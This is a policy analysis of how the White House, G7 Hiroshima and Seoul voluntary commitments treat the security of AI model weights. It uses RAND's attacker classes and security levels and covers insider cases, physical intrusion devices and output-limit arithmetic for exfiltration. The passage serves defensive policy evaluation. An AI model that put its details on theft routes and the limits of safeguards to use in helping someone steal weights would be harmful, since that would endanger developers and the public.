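# Model Weight Security in International Voluntary AI Commitments

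## What are model weights, and how can their protection be graded?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a company adjusts these numbers, often many billions of them, until the model's outputs are good. The finished model uses them to turn a user's input into an output. Since 2023, many of the largest AI companies have promised governments that they will protect the weights of their most capable models from theft, in pledges organised by the White House, the G7 and the hosts of the AI Seoul Summit. Judging what those promises are worth requires knowing what a thief would get and how to measure protection against different kinds of thief.

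### What a thief gets

The fullest public study is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research institute. RAND concentrates on weights because they are the product of nearly all the expensive work of building a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model takes computing power, data and research expertise, but someone who copies the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which they might be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND puts the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

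Most of a developer's safeguards are outside the weight file. A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own servers, where it can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and suspend accounts. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere avoids these controls. Training can build some safeguards into the weights themselves, for example by teaching the model to decline questions about weapons, but anyone who holds the weights can train them further and may well remove the refusals. The RAND follow-up *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a stolen weight file as an "immediate, deployable capability".

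Nor can anyone undo the theft. A bank can cancel a stolen card, but a developer has no way to cancel a file on somebody else's disk, and each copy can produce more. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. (If a company publishes a model's weights on purpose, guarding its own copies no longer serves any purpose, and RAND leaves such models out.)

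The size of model weights helps defenders. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it. Most people who use the weights at work also don't need to read the whole file.

### Insiders and buildings

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access exposes the weights, whether willingly, under pressure or by mistake. The clearest AI case so far involves documents rather than weights. TechSpot reports that between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems into a personal cloud account. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.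 Ding already had access to the material through the job. An engineer with similar access to a weight file could copy it too, though the file's size would make the transfer easier to spot.

Physical security is control over who and what can reach the buildings, servers and devices on which a company stores or uses the weights. In one failure RAND cites, attackers posing as overnight janitors fitted keyloggers, which record what people type, to computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. A similar device in a server room could capture the password or key that unlocks encrypted weights the next time an authorised person logs in, so encryption alone is not enough. Equipment for physical attacks can be easy to buy; RAND found a USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip on sale for $180.

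One person can pose both risks. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in a USB port behind a conference-room television. The complaint alleges that the engineer had been near the room half a dozen times the month before without authority to use it. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, and the engineer later pleaded not guilty, as the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November. Whatever the court finds, badge checks at the entrance offer little protection against people who are authorised to enter.

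### What kind of promise a voluntary commitment is

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to one or more governments, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023, seven companies made one to the Biden administration. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitment's text singled out model weights and mentioned insider threats. They also thought it unclear how forceful such promises would be without legislation.

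A law, by contrast, binds every company within its scope, including those that would never have signed a voluntary commitment, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A technical standard sets out requirements detailed enough to check, but it binds nobody until a law or contract requires it or a customer insists on it. NIST SP 800-171, for example, lists the US government's security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. A company policy is a set of rules that a firm writes for itself and can change, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from late 2023.

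In practice the categories overlap. A company might promise a government that it will publish a policy, and take the policy's security levels from a standard. If a legislature later makes the policy enforceable, the consequences of ignoring it change, even though the wording can stay the same.

### Five attackers and five levels

A graded standard has ordered levels, each defined by how capable an attacker the defences must withstand. RAND's scale has such levels, but RAND offers them as a guide for security teams and says they are neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

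RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and gave each a rough headcount, time and budget for a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
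| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
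| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

To decide which defences belonged in each level, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It then asked experts to rate how feasible each would be for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally put a defence against a particular attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight methods looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company defending only against criminals could reasonably ignore them. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3.

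OC3 includes both a ten-person criminal group and a lone disgruntled employee because, according to RAND, defending against either costs about the same. The defenses only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets, but a company could implement the measures that stop hackers and leave out much of what stops employees.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its attackers. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

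### What changes between SL2, SL3 and SL4

At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, logs every access and trains all staff in security. The full relevant development team may still have access, including any engineer who wants to copy the weights. RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

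At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly and must work through restricted interfaces. RAND suggests that at most 100 people have flexible but output-limited access, 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies. The company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also hires outside testers and gives them an employee's credentials to see how far they get.

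RAND describes an interface that lets a researcher run any code on the server but limits output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, extracting a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years. But models often work acceptably when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, which would shrink a file stored at 16 bits to a quarter of its size and cut the time to about 71 years. If a quarter of the model were enough to be dangerous, as RAND thinks possible for some designs, the time would fall to about 18 years. This is why RAND advises treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. Its experts argued heatedly over such output limits and over how many people should have access. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was neither necessary nor feasible.

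At SL4, hardware instead of software enforces the cap, which covers every connection out of the protected area and limits the total data leaving to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. Changes to code that touches the weights wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see and block them. People with direct access go through a reliability programme comparable to the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

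Higher levels also give more protection against a device hidden in the server room. At SL2, guards admit only authorised people and the company logs visitors. Renting space from a standard cloud provider is enough to meet this level. At SL3, at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints separate the machines from any public space. Staff also sweep the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices. RAND suggests hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for devices, so a well-hidden device might still operate for a few weeks. At SL4, nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick into or near the protected area, and no one person or pair can enter without further approval. Technicians also remove spare USB ports or fill them with epoxy. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet this level, since the company needs at least a separate room for its own hardware.

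### Revisions since 2024

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes, their budgets and the five levels for weights without changing their substance. They renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to make room for a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind a model. A company might choose WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights, so anyone citing "level 4" now has to specify which of the two it protects.

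*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for AI data centres based on the top level, SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* page applies SL5 to networks, buildings, staff and suppliers, and describes it as protection "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors". That is a firmer claim than RAND's "plausibly", so the two organisations may not mean the same thing by SL5.

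The attacker budgets may also be going out of date. Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If a $10,000 operation can soon do what used to cost $1 million, a company that wants to stay at SL2 will need measures that RAND placed at SL3.

### Naming a measure and naming an attacker

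A company that promises "insider safeguards" can keep its promise with any measure of that type, such as regular security training, screening every six months, or a hardware cap on what can leave the server room. RAND places these at SL2, SL3 and SL4 respectively, so a company could keep the promise while its own employees remained one of the biggest threats to the weights.

Suppose instead that the company promises to withstand a senior researcher who has turned against it. This commits the company to a result that training alone would not achieve. The company also has to secure routes of attack it might otherwise neglect. RAND points out that extra spending against hackers does not make up for a gap in physical security, and that one forgotten, less secure copy of the weights can defeat all the other protections. As attackers improve, the company has to add measures to keep meeting its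 promise.

Results are hard to check, however. An inspector cannot observe whether a hundred skilled people with $10 million would fail to steal the weights, and even RAND's experts could not agree on what would stop attackers at the upper levels. Lists of measures are easier to check, but a company may follow the list and overlook its particular weaknesses. RAND's compromise is to define each level by the attacker it should withstand and attach a list of measures as an estimate of the minimum needed. That seems about right for weights. General cybersecurity frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, which is reasonable when the organisation bears its own losses, but the theft of a dangerous model could hurt many people who had no say in how its developer guarded it.

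RAND's levels describe what it takes to stop a given attacker, but RAND does not say which models need which level. Two companies could adopt the same five levels and then choose SL2 and SL4 for equally capable models. A common standard would therefore also need an agreed rule for deciding, from a model's capabilities, which attackers its developer must be able to stop.

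## What do the White House, G7 and Seoul texts say about weights?

The three main international texts on weight security list types of measures, such as insider safeguards, but never state how capable an attacker those measures must stop. The Biden administration published the first in July 2023. The G7 governments reused much of its wording and extended it that October in their Hiroshima Code, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The British and South Korean governments included a much shorter version in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The table compares the clauses on weights, with the original wording in quotation marks.

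| | White House, 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset protected | "proprietary and unreleased model weights" | Model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | "proprietary and unreleased model weights" |
| Insiders | Access only for people whose "job function requires it"; a "robust insider threat detection program" | The same programme, with limited access to weights as an example | "insider threat safeguards" |
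| Buildings and hardware | An "appropriately secure environment" | "physical security"; "cyber/physical access controls"; an "appropriately secure environment" | Nothing |
| Verbs | "Invest in"; "will treat"; "requires" | "Invest in and implement"; "may include"; "should" | "invest in" |
| Models in scope | July: more powerful than the industry frontier. September: more powerful than the company's own best model | "the most advanced AI systems" | General-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced |
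| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody at first; the G7 promised monitoring tools | Nobody; companies report publicly on the numbered paragraphs only |

### The White House commitments

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House fact sheet of 21 July 2023, lists the first seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight promises. The heading of the third commits companies to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Three sentences of explanation follow, and the whole point is about 100 words long.

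In the first of those sentences, companies promise to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, especially with regard to cyber and insider risks. The second commits them to limiting access to people whose job requires it and setting up a programme to detect insider threats, consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Under the third, they must store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". This is as close as point 3 comes to physical security, and "environment" could mean a locked building, a well-configured server or both.

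The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model is not yet on the market, in which case the promise would lapse at launch, or that the company has not published the weights, which would include those of models customers use through the company's servers. The fact sheet points to the second reading, since in it the companies agree that weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". That reading also makes more sense because a thief gains just as much from stealing a model after launch as before.

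A separate paragraph on scope limits the July 2023 commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Taken literally, point 3 therefore did not cover GPT-4's weights, even though OpenAI had not published them and they were among the most valuable in the world.

The scope also depends on what date "current" refers to. If the frontier means the models on the market in July 2023, practically every leading model since then is covered. If the frontier moves, a new model is covered only until its own launch, when it becomes one of the released models that a covered model has to outperform. The drafters surely meant the fixed date, but they did not write it down.

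The scope changed when eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The text for this round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, keeps point 3 word for word but covers models that are more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has produced.

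This was a sensible fix, because a company whose models were well behind GPT-4 could have signed under the July test and then had nothing to protect for years. The September test covers that company's next model if it is better than its current best. It still excludes the existing best model and any later model that is cheaper or smaller but not better. The two tests give nearly the same result for a company at the frontier. Neither document makes clear whether the seven July signatories also moved to the new test.

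The September text also adds an introductory sentence about how AI companies' responsibilities differ by role, but all eight companies signed the same point 3. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that this was a poor fit, because some signatories largely do not develop models and so have few weights to guard. They propose separate commitments for specific companies or for each layer of the supply chain.

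Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. By then nobody had set up a way to monitor what the companies were doing, which Wang and colleagues regard as a basic design flaw. In point 6, the companies agreed to publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests. Those reports do not have to cover weight security, so a company can meet this commitment without saying anything about it in public.

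The signatories intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The commitments don't specify whose regulations would count, which is awkward for companies that operate in dozens of countries. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but according to Wang and colleagues it did not undo the commitments.

### From Washington to the G7

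The G7 had already launched its Hiroshima AI Process when the seven companies signed. The process began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The Biden administration wanted its commitments to shape the result. Its July fact sheet lists 20 governments it had already consulted about them, including all six other G7 countries. About a week later, Blinken and Raimondo, the US secretaries of state and commerce, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work through the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise these commitments".

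The US State Department later wrote, in the AI governance chapter of its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), that the US had "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the G7. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* describes the underlying principles as joint work by the EU and the other G7 members. Because a government has an obvious interest in taking credit for an international agreement, the drafts are better evidence than the State Department's statement.

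G7 members released the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* on 13 October 2023, and the European Commission collected comments on them until 20 October, according to the law firm Covington (2023). Principle 6 consists of a heading and one sentence. The heading already contains the White House phrase "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", preceded by "physical security". The sentence lists a few things the safeguards "may include". The principle does not mention job functions, trade secrets or secure environments.

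Ten days after the comment period closed, the G7 leaders published the finished *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which turns the principles into more detailed instructions for developers. Principle 6 became Action 6 and grew to about 190 words. Some of the additions are original, and others come straight from point 3.

| Part of Action 6 | Where it comes from | What the G7 changed or added |
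|---|---|---|
| Heading | Partly White House | Added "implement", "physical security" and coverage of the whole AI lifecycle |
| Securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, for example through "cyber/physical access controls" | New | All of this except datasets was in the October draft |
| Assessing cybersecurity risks and adopting policies and technical solutions to match | New | Absent from the October draft |
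| Storing and working with weights in an "appropriately secure environment" | White House, almost word for word | Added "with limited access" and the risk of "unauthorized access" |
| Managing vulnerabilities and regularly reviewing security measures | New | Absent from the October draft |
| A "robust insider threat detection program" that matches the protection of the most valuable trade secrets | White House, word for word | Turned limits on access into an example; dropped the job-function test |

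The borrowing goes beyond Action 6. The G7's Action 1 lists dangers that developers should test for, and several entries closely follow the White House's first commitment. Both texts add that offensive cyber capabilities might have "useful defensive applications" and so belong in some systems. Both mention models that might "self-replicate", in quotation marks. The G7 entry on weapons has "design acquisition" where the White House has "design, acquisition", and the comma seems to have been lost in copying. Officials working independently might well have agreed that weights need protection, but they are unlikely to have arrived at all of these similarities.

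### What the G7 added and what it lost

The most important addition in the G7 text is physical security, which appears in the heading and again in the list of access controls. The White House text at most implies it with the word "environment". A device in a server room, of the kind described earlier, therefore plainly falls under Action 6. However, the access controls are listed under "may include", so the text leaves open how much a company has to do about such a device.

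The only purpose given for the secure environment in the White House text is to prevent unsanctioned release. The G7 text adds a second, preventing unauthorised access. Only the G7 wording clearly covers an intruder who runs a model on the developer's own servers, or quietly alters its weights, without releasing anything.

The new duties in Action 6 to assess risks, manage vulnerabilities and review security measures concern the upkeep of security, whereas Point 3 could be read as a list of things to set up once. Under Action 6, an organisation should keep looking for weaknesses and check from time to time that its defences are still good enough. These duties are standard in general cybersecurity and not specific to AI.

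The G7 Code, published in October, also omits July's promise to treat weights as core intellectual property and its rule that only people whose job requires access may have it. Losing the access rule seems to matter more, because under it a company had to be able to justify each person's access, while "limited access" requires only that some staff be excluded. The Code mentions access again, but as one example of what an insider programme might involve rather than as the separate duty it was in July.

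The Code's scope is wider and vaguer than the White House text's. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and generative AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that the G7 avoided a rigid definition so that the Code could keep up with the technology. They also point out that there is no agreed criterion, such as training computation or dataset size, for deciding which systems count as advanced. More generally, they think a lack of specificity limits the Code's practical use and suggest that future work could draw on established information-security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001.

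The sentence about secure storage also has no exception for weights that a developer chooses to publish. Under a strict reading, a company that publishes its weights should still keep them in a secure environment with limited access. Presumably nobody intends this, and the Code asks organisations to act in proportion to the risks, which gives them grounds not to apply the sentence to published weights.

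In the preamble, the G7 accepts that jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions, a sentence that was already in the October draft. One G7 government could therefore turn Action 6 into detailed rules while another left it as advice, and both would be acting consistently with the Code. Like the White House, the G7 governments presented their text as a stopgap. They describe the Code as guidance for the period in which they develop more lasting or detailed rules, and as a "living document" that they will review.

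No company signed the Code when it appeared. The document lists no signatories, and in their statement of 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) only called on developers to commit to applying it. Universities, charities and public bodies may endorse the Code as well as companies. The governments promised to develop tools for monitoring how organisations apply it, with help from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. G7 ministers later repeated the plan, and the OECD launched a reporting tool in February 2025.

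### The Seoul Commitments

The third text came out on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), first names 16 companies, which affirm that they will implement "current best practices". The eight practices listed next match the eight White House headings in the same order, from red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) to helping solve the world's greatest challenges. The third practice repeats the heading of point 3 in the White House text word for word.

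The Seoul text takes that heading from the White House commitments but leaves out the explanation underneath. A Seoul signatory promises to invest in insider threat safeguards, but does not promise to limit access by job function, run a detection programme or keep the weights in a secure environment. The Seoul text also omits physical security, which Britain, one of the two host governments, had endorsed as a G7 member less than seven months earlier. The organisers probably preferred the older White House headings because so many of the companies had already agreed to them.

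Weights come up once more in the numbered commitments that follow the list, which are part of Seoul's best-known promise, that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks. Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will keep these risks within limits that they set themselves, and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" are one example of how they might do so. The phrase "robust security controls" is also in the heading of Action 6, but it is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

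Paragraph VII commits companies to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, which include the example about weights in paragraph III. The promise to invest in safeguards is in the best-practice list, outside the numbered paragraphs, so companies have no duty to report on it. They can also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, but should then share those details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed public account of how a company guards its weights would also help people trying to steal them. Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking their adherence.

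The Seoul text improves on the scope of the White House text. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which includes a company's current flagship if it is level with the best in the world. The White House wording covered only models better than those that already existed. But a signatory whose best model is a year behind the leaders may have no frontier model for the Seoul promise to cover, even if that model would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

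### Who signed in Seoul

Nine of the 16 original signatories had already made the same promise to the White House: the seven companies that made it in July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI (United States), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi), and Zhipu.ai (China).

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records one later change, which added more organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. They raised the total to 20 and the number of Chinese companies from one to three. Nvidia had already made the same promise about weights when it signed the White House text in 2023.

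The Chinese signatures are the most surprising. Washington consulted 20 governments in 2023, including those of Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, but not China's. Three Chinese companies have nevertheless accepted, word for word, a sentence that first appeared in a White House document. No one seems to have asked them to sign the longer text, which refers to detection programmes and trade secrets, and they might have been less willing to do so.

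### What the common wording is worth

The drafting history suggests that the three texts agree because later drafters copied wording that the White House had worked out with seven companies in the summer of 2023, after consulting other countries. Since governments do not seem to have reached the same answer independently, this early agreement is weak evidence that the wording is right. The G7 governments' own additions, the first of which was physical security, are better evidence of what other countries thought was missing.

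Copying earlier wording means that companies signing in both Washington and Seoul don't face conflicting promises, and governments that join later can start from language the largest developers have already accepted. But it also repeats gaps, such as the lack of a definition of "unreleased" in both the July 2023 White House text and the Seoul text.

The wording also did not become steadily stronger as it spread. The White House text has about 100 words on weights, the G7 text about 190, and the Seoul text 14, or a few more if paragraph III counts. The G7 text is the most detailed but began with no signatories. The Seoul text, which reached companies in China and the Gulf, is the least detailed.

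As a result, companies on the Seoul list have made different promises about weights. Ten of the 20 also signed the White House text and so accepted its rules on access, detection and secure storage for the models it covers. The other ten (Mistral, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) signed only the shorter Seoul text.

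## How much does the wording require on insiders and physical security?

The wording requires very little and leaves the rest to each company. A company that signed the White House text has to restrict access to its weights, run some kind of programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights somewhere it regards as secure. A company that signed only the Seoul commitments has to spend something on insider safeguards.

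### Six tests

An outsider who wants to hold a company to a security promise needs answers to six questions:

- Which attacker must the defences stop?
- Which asset do they protect?
- Which measure will the company take?
- How strong does the measure have to be?
- By when must it be in place?
- What evidence will show that it is?

In the table, a clause gets a "yes" if two people who disagreed about whether a company had met it could settle the question by checking the facts. It gets a "partly" if it narrows what the company must do but leaves the rest to the company.

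| Clause | Attacker | Asset | Measure | Strength | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: access only where the job requires it | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| White House: insider detection programme | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| White House: secure environment | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Hiroshima: physical security and access controls | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
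| Hiroshima: secure environment with limited access | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Hiroshima: insider detection programme | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Seoul: insider threat safeguards | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |

Only two of the 42 entries are a "yes". One is for the job-function rule in point 3 of the White House text. An inspector could check compliance by asking what each person with access to the weights does. If a recruiter has access, for example, the company has broken its promise. But the company writes the job descriptions, so it can still give access to as many engineers as it likes. The other "yes" is for the storage clause in the G7 Code, which applies to "the model weights of advanced AI systems" with no further condition.

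The phrase "insider threat" at least refers to people with legitimate access, but it covers both a contractor who copies a file on the last day of the job and a senior engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has spent two years recruiting. A monthly review of the access logs might catch the contractor but could miss the engineer, who may have helped build the logging system.

No clause on insiders or physical security has a deadline. In the introduction to the White House text, companies make the commitments "immediately", but a company that is still "establishing" its detection programme three years later has not clearly broken its commitment. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, companies do have a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, which is the next summit, in France.

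The commitments also require little evidence that companies have secured their model weights. In point 1 of the White House text, companies promise to publish their safety procedures and how they red-team their models, but point 3, on weight security, has no equivalent. Action 5 of the Hiroshima Code comes closer because it has organisations disclose their risk management policies, but a policy with one general sentence about security would probably satisfy it.

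The White House text is more precise about marking AI-generated audio and images. Under point 5, the mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user, and the default voices of AI assistants are exempt. Nothing in point 3 is as detailed as that exemption. This is likely because anyone can check a watermark but few outsiders will ever see inside a server room, so the companies had more reason to settle the details of watermarking in advance.

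### Words that each company defines

Action 6 of the Hiroshima Code is about 190 words long. It uses "robust" twice and "appropriate" or "appropriately" three times, along with "adequate", "suitable" and "a high standard". None of these terms comes with a number, a named method or an example of what would fall short.

The wording has some force because Action 6 calls for cybersecurity appropriate to "the risks involved", and companies sometimes describe those risks themselves. A company that has told the public its model could help someone make a biological weapon will struggle to argue that a badge reader is appropriate protection. But the company can be held to this only if it has been candid about the model and someone is in a position to press the point.

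Under both the White House and Hiroshima texts, the insider programme should be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. This standard looks firmer because an inspector could compare the two, but it depends on the company's own practices. It therefore requires a great deal of a company that guards its secrets closely and almost nothing of one that leaves them on a shared drive.

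Trade secret protection is also the wrong benchmark for securing a dangerous model. A company has reason to spend up to roughly what it would lose if a secret were stolen, and that amount excludes the harm a thief could do to other people with the weights.

The Google case described earlier shows how low the benchmark could be even at a leading company. The engineer copied trade secrets for about a year, until April 2023. Three months later, Google in effect promised to protect its weights from insiders as well as it protected its trade secrets. It may well have tightened its controls since, but the wording did not require it to.

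### When is a model "released"?

The fact sheet that accompanied the July 2023 commitments suggests that "unreleased" weights are weights the company has not published, as discussed earlier. But the scope paragraph of the commitments describes GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as "currently released models", although the developers kept the weights secret and only let customers use the models. If "released" means the same thing in point 3, the promise to protect a model's weights ends when the model goes on sale.

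The heading of point 3 is also ambiguous. "Proprietary and unreleased model weights" could mean weights that are both proprietary and unreleased, or it could mean two groups of weights. On the second reading, point 3 covers the secret weights of a model already on sale, because they are proprietary. But the explanation under the heading mentions only unreleased weights.

The narrow reading would cover a few months of testing and leave out the whole period in which the developer runs the model for customers, often from copies in several data centres. Presumably no security team protects weights only during testing, but anyone judging whether a company broke its commitment still needs to know which reading applies. The phrase "weights the company has not published" would have made that clear.

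The G7 partly resolved the ambiguity. Its storage clause covers the weights of advanced systems whether or not those systems are on sale, and "proprietary and unreleased" appears only in an example of what an insider threat programme might do. The Seoul organisers then returned to the White House heading, which brought the ambiguity back.

### Physical security without particulars

The G7 put "physical security" in the heading of Action 6 but never explained it. The closest it came was one optional example, "appropriate cyber/physical access controls". The slash could mean "and" or "or", so a company that controls access entirely through software could read it as "or" and leave physical access to its landlord.

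The Code also does not specify which buildings a company should secure. Many AI companies rent servers in a cloud provider's buildings. The provider's technicians have physical access to the machines, and the AI company may not know who they are. An AI company could reasonably read "physical security" as a duty to protect its own offices, to choose a careful provider, or to inspect the provider's buildings. Inspection costs far more than the other two. The Code also does not mention cleaners, visitors, phones or hidden devices, although these are the usual means of a physical attack.

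### Two companies that both comply

Take two invented companies, BadgeCo and VaultCo. Each has 300 employees and one frontier model, which it runs for customers without publishing the weights.

At BadgeCo, employees badge in at the front door, sign a confidentiality agreement on their first day and take an hour of security training a year. All 120 people who work on the model can read the weights, which are stored on servers rented from a large cloud provider. The servers log every access, and a security engineer checks the logs once a month for anything odd. BadgeCo protects its source code in the same way.

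VaultCo checks the background of everyone it hires and screens people with access to the weights again every six months. Twenty people can copy the weights, and each request needs a second person's approval. Everyone else works through an interface that limits how much data can come out. The servers are in an isolated room behind two staffed checkpoints, and guards sweep the room for intruders every hour and for hidden devices every month. Outside testers with an employee's login regularly try to take the weights.

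BadgeCo can argue that it meets each clause. All 120 people need the weights for their jobs. The monthly log review is its detection programme, and it matches the protection of the source code. A reputable cloud provider is an appropriately secure environment. The badge readers are physical security, and the monthly review also fulfils the G7's duty to check regularly that the measures still work. Under the Seoul commitments, BadgeCo can count its spending on the readers and the training as investment in insider threat safeguards.

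Most security professionals would say that BadgeCo's programme is not "robust", but BadgeCo could reply that it has never lost a file. Nothing in the wording settles the dispute, and none of the three texts named anyone to decide it. VaultCo and BadgeCo could both announce that they had "robust insider threat safeguards", and their customers could not tell from the announcements which company had which programme.

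On the RAND scale, BadgeCo is at about SL2 for insiders and physical security, because it keeps the weights on servers, logs access and trains its staff. VaultCo is at about SL3. It falls short of SL4, which requires hardware that caps the flow of data out of the protected area and further approval even when two people enter together, presumably because two people can conspire. Either company would rate lower if its network defences were worse. In RAND's terms, BadgeCo is prepared for a lone professional with $10,000, while VaultCo is prepared for a criminal group with $1 million or a rogue employee. RAND does not count insiders among the attackers SL2 should stop, so BadgeCo can keep a promise about insiders with a level of security that isn't meant to stop them.

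BadgeCo would plainly break the White House text if it gave its sales staff copies of the weights or had no detection programme at all. The only clear breach of the Seoul text would be to spend nothing.

### The recording device at OpenAI

One test of the wording is the case of an OpenAI engineer accused in October 2026 of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Ifeng's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that the engineer had joined in July 2025 and worked in a product team, and it dates the planting to about 28 September. OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September.

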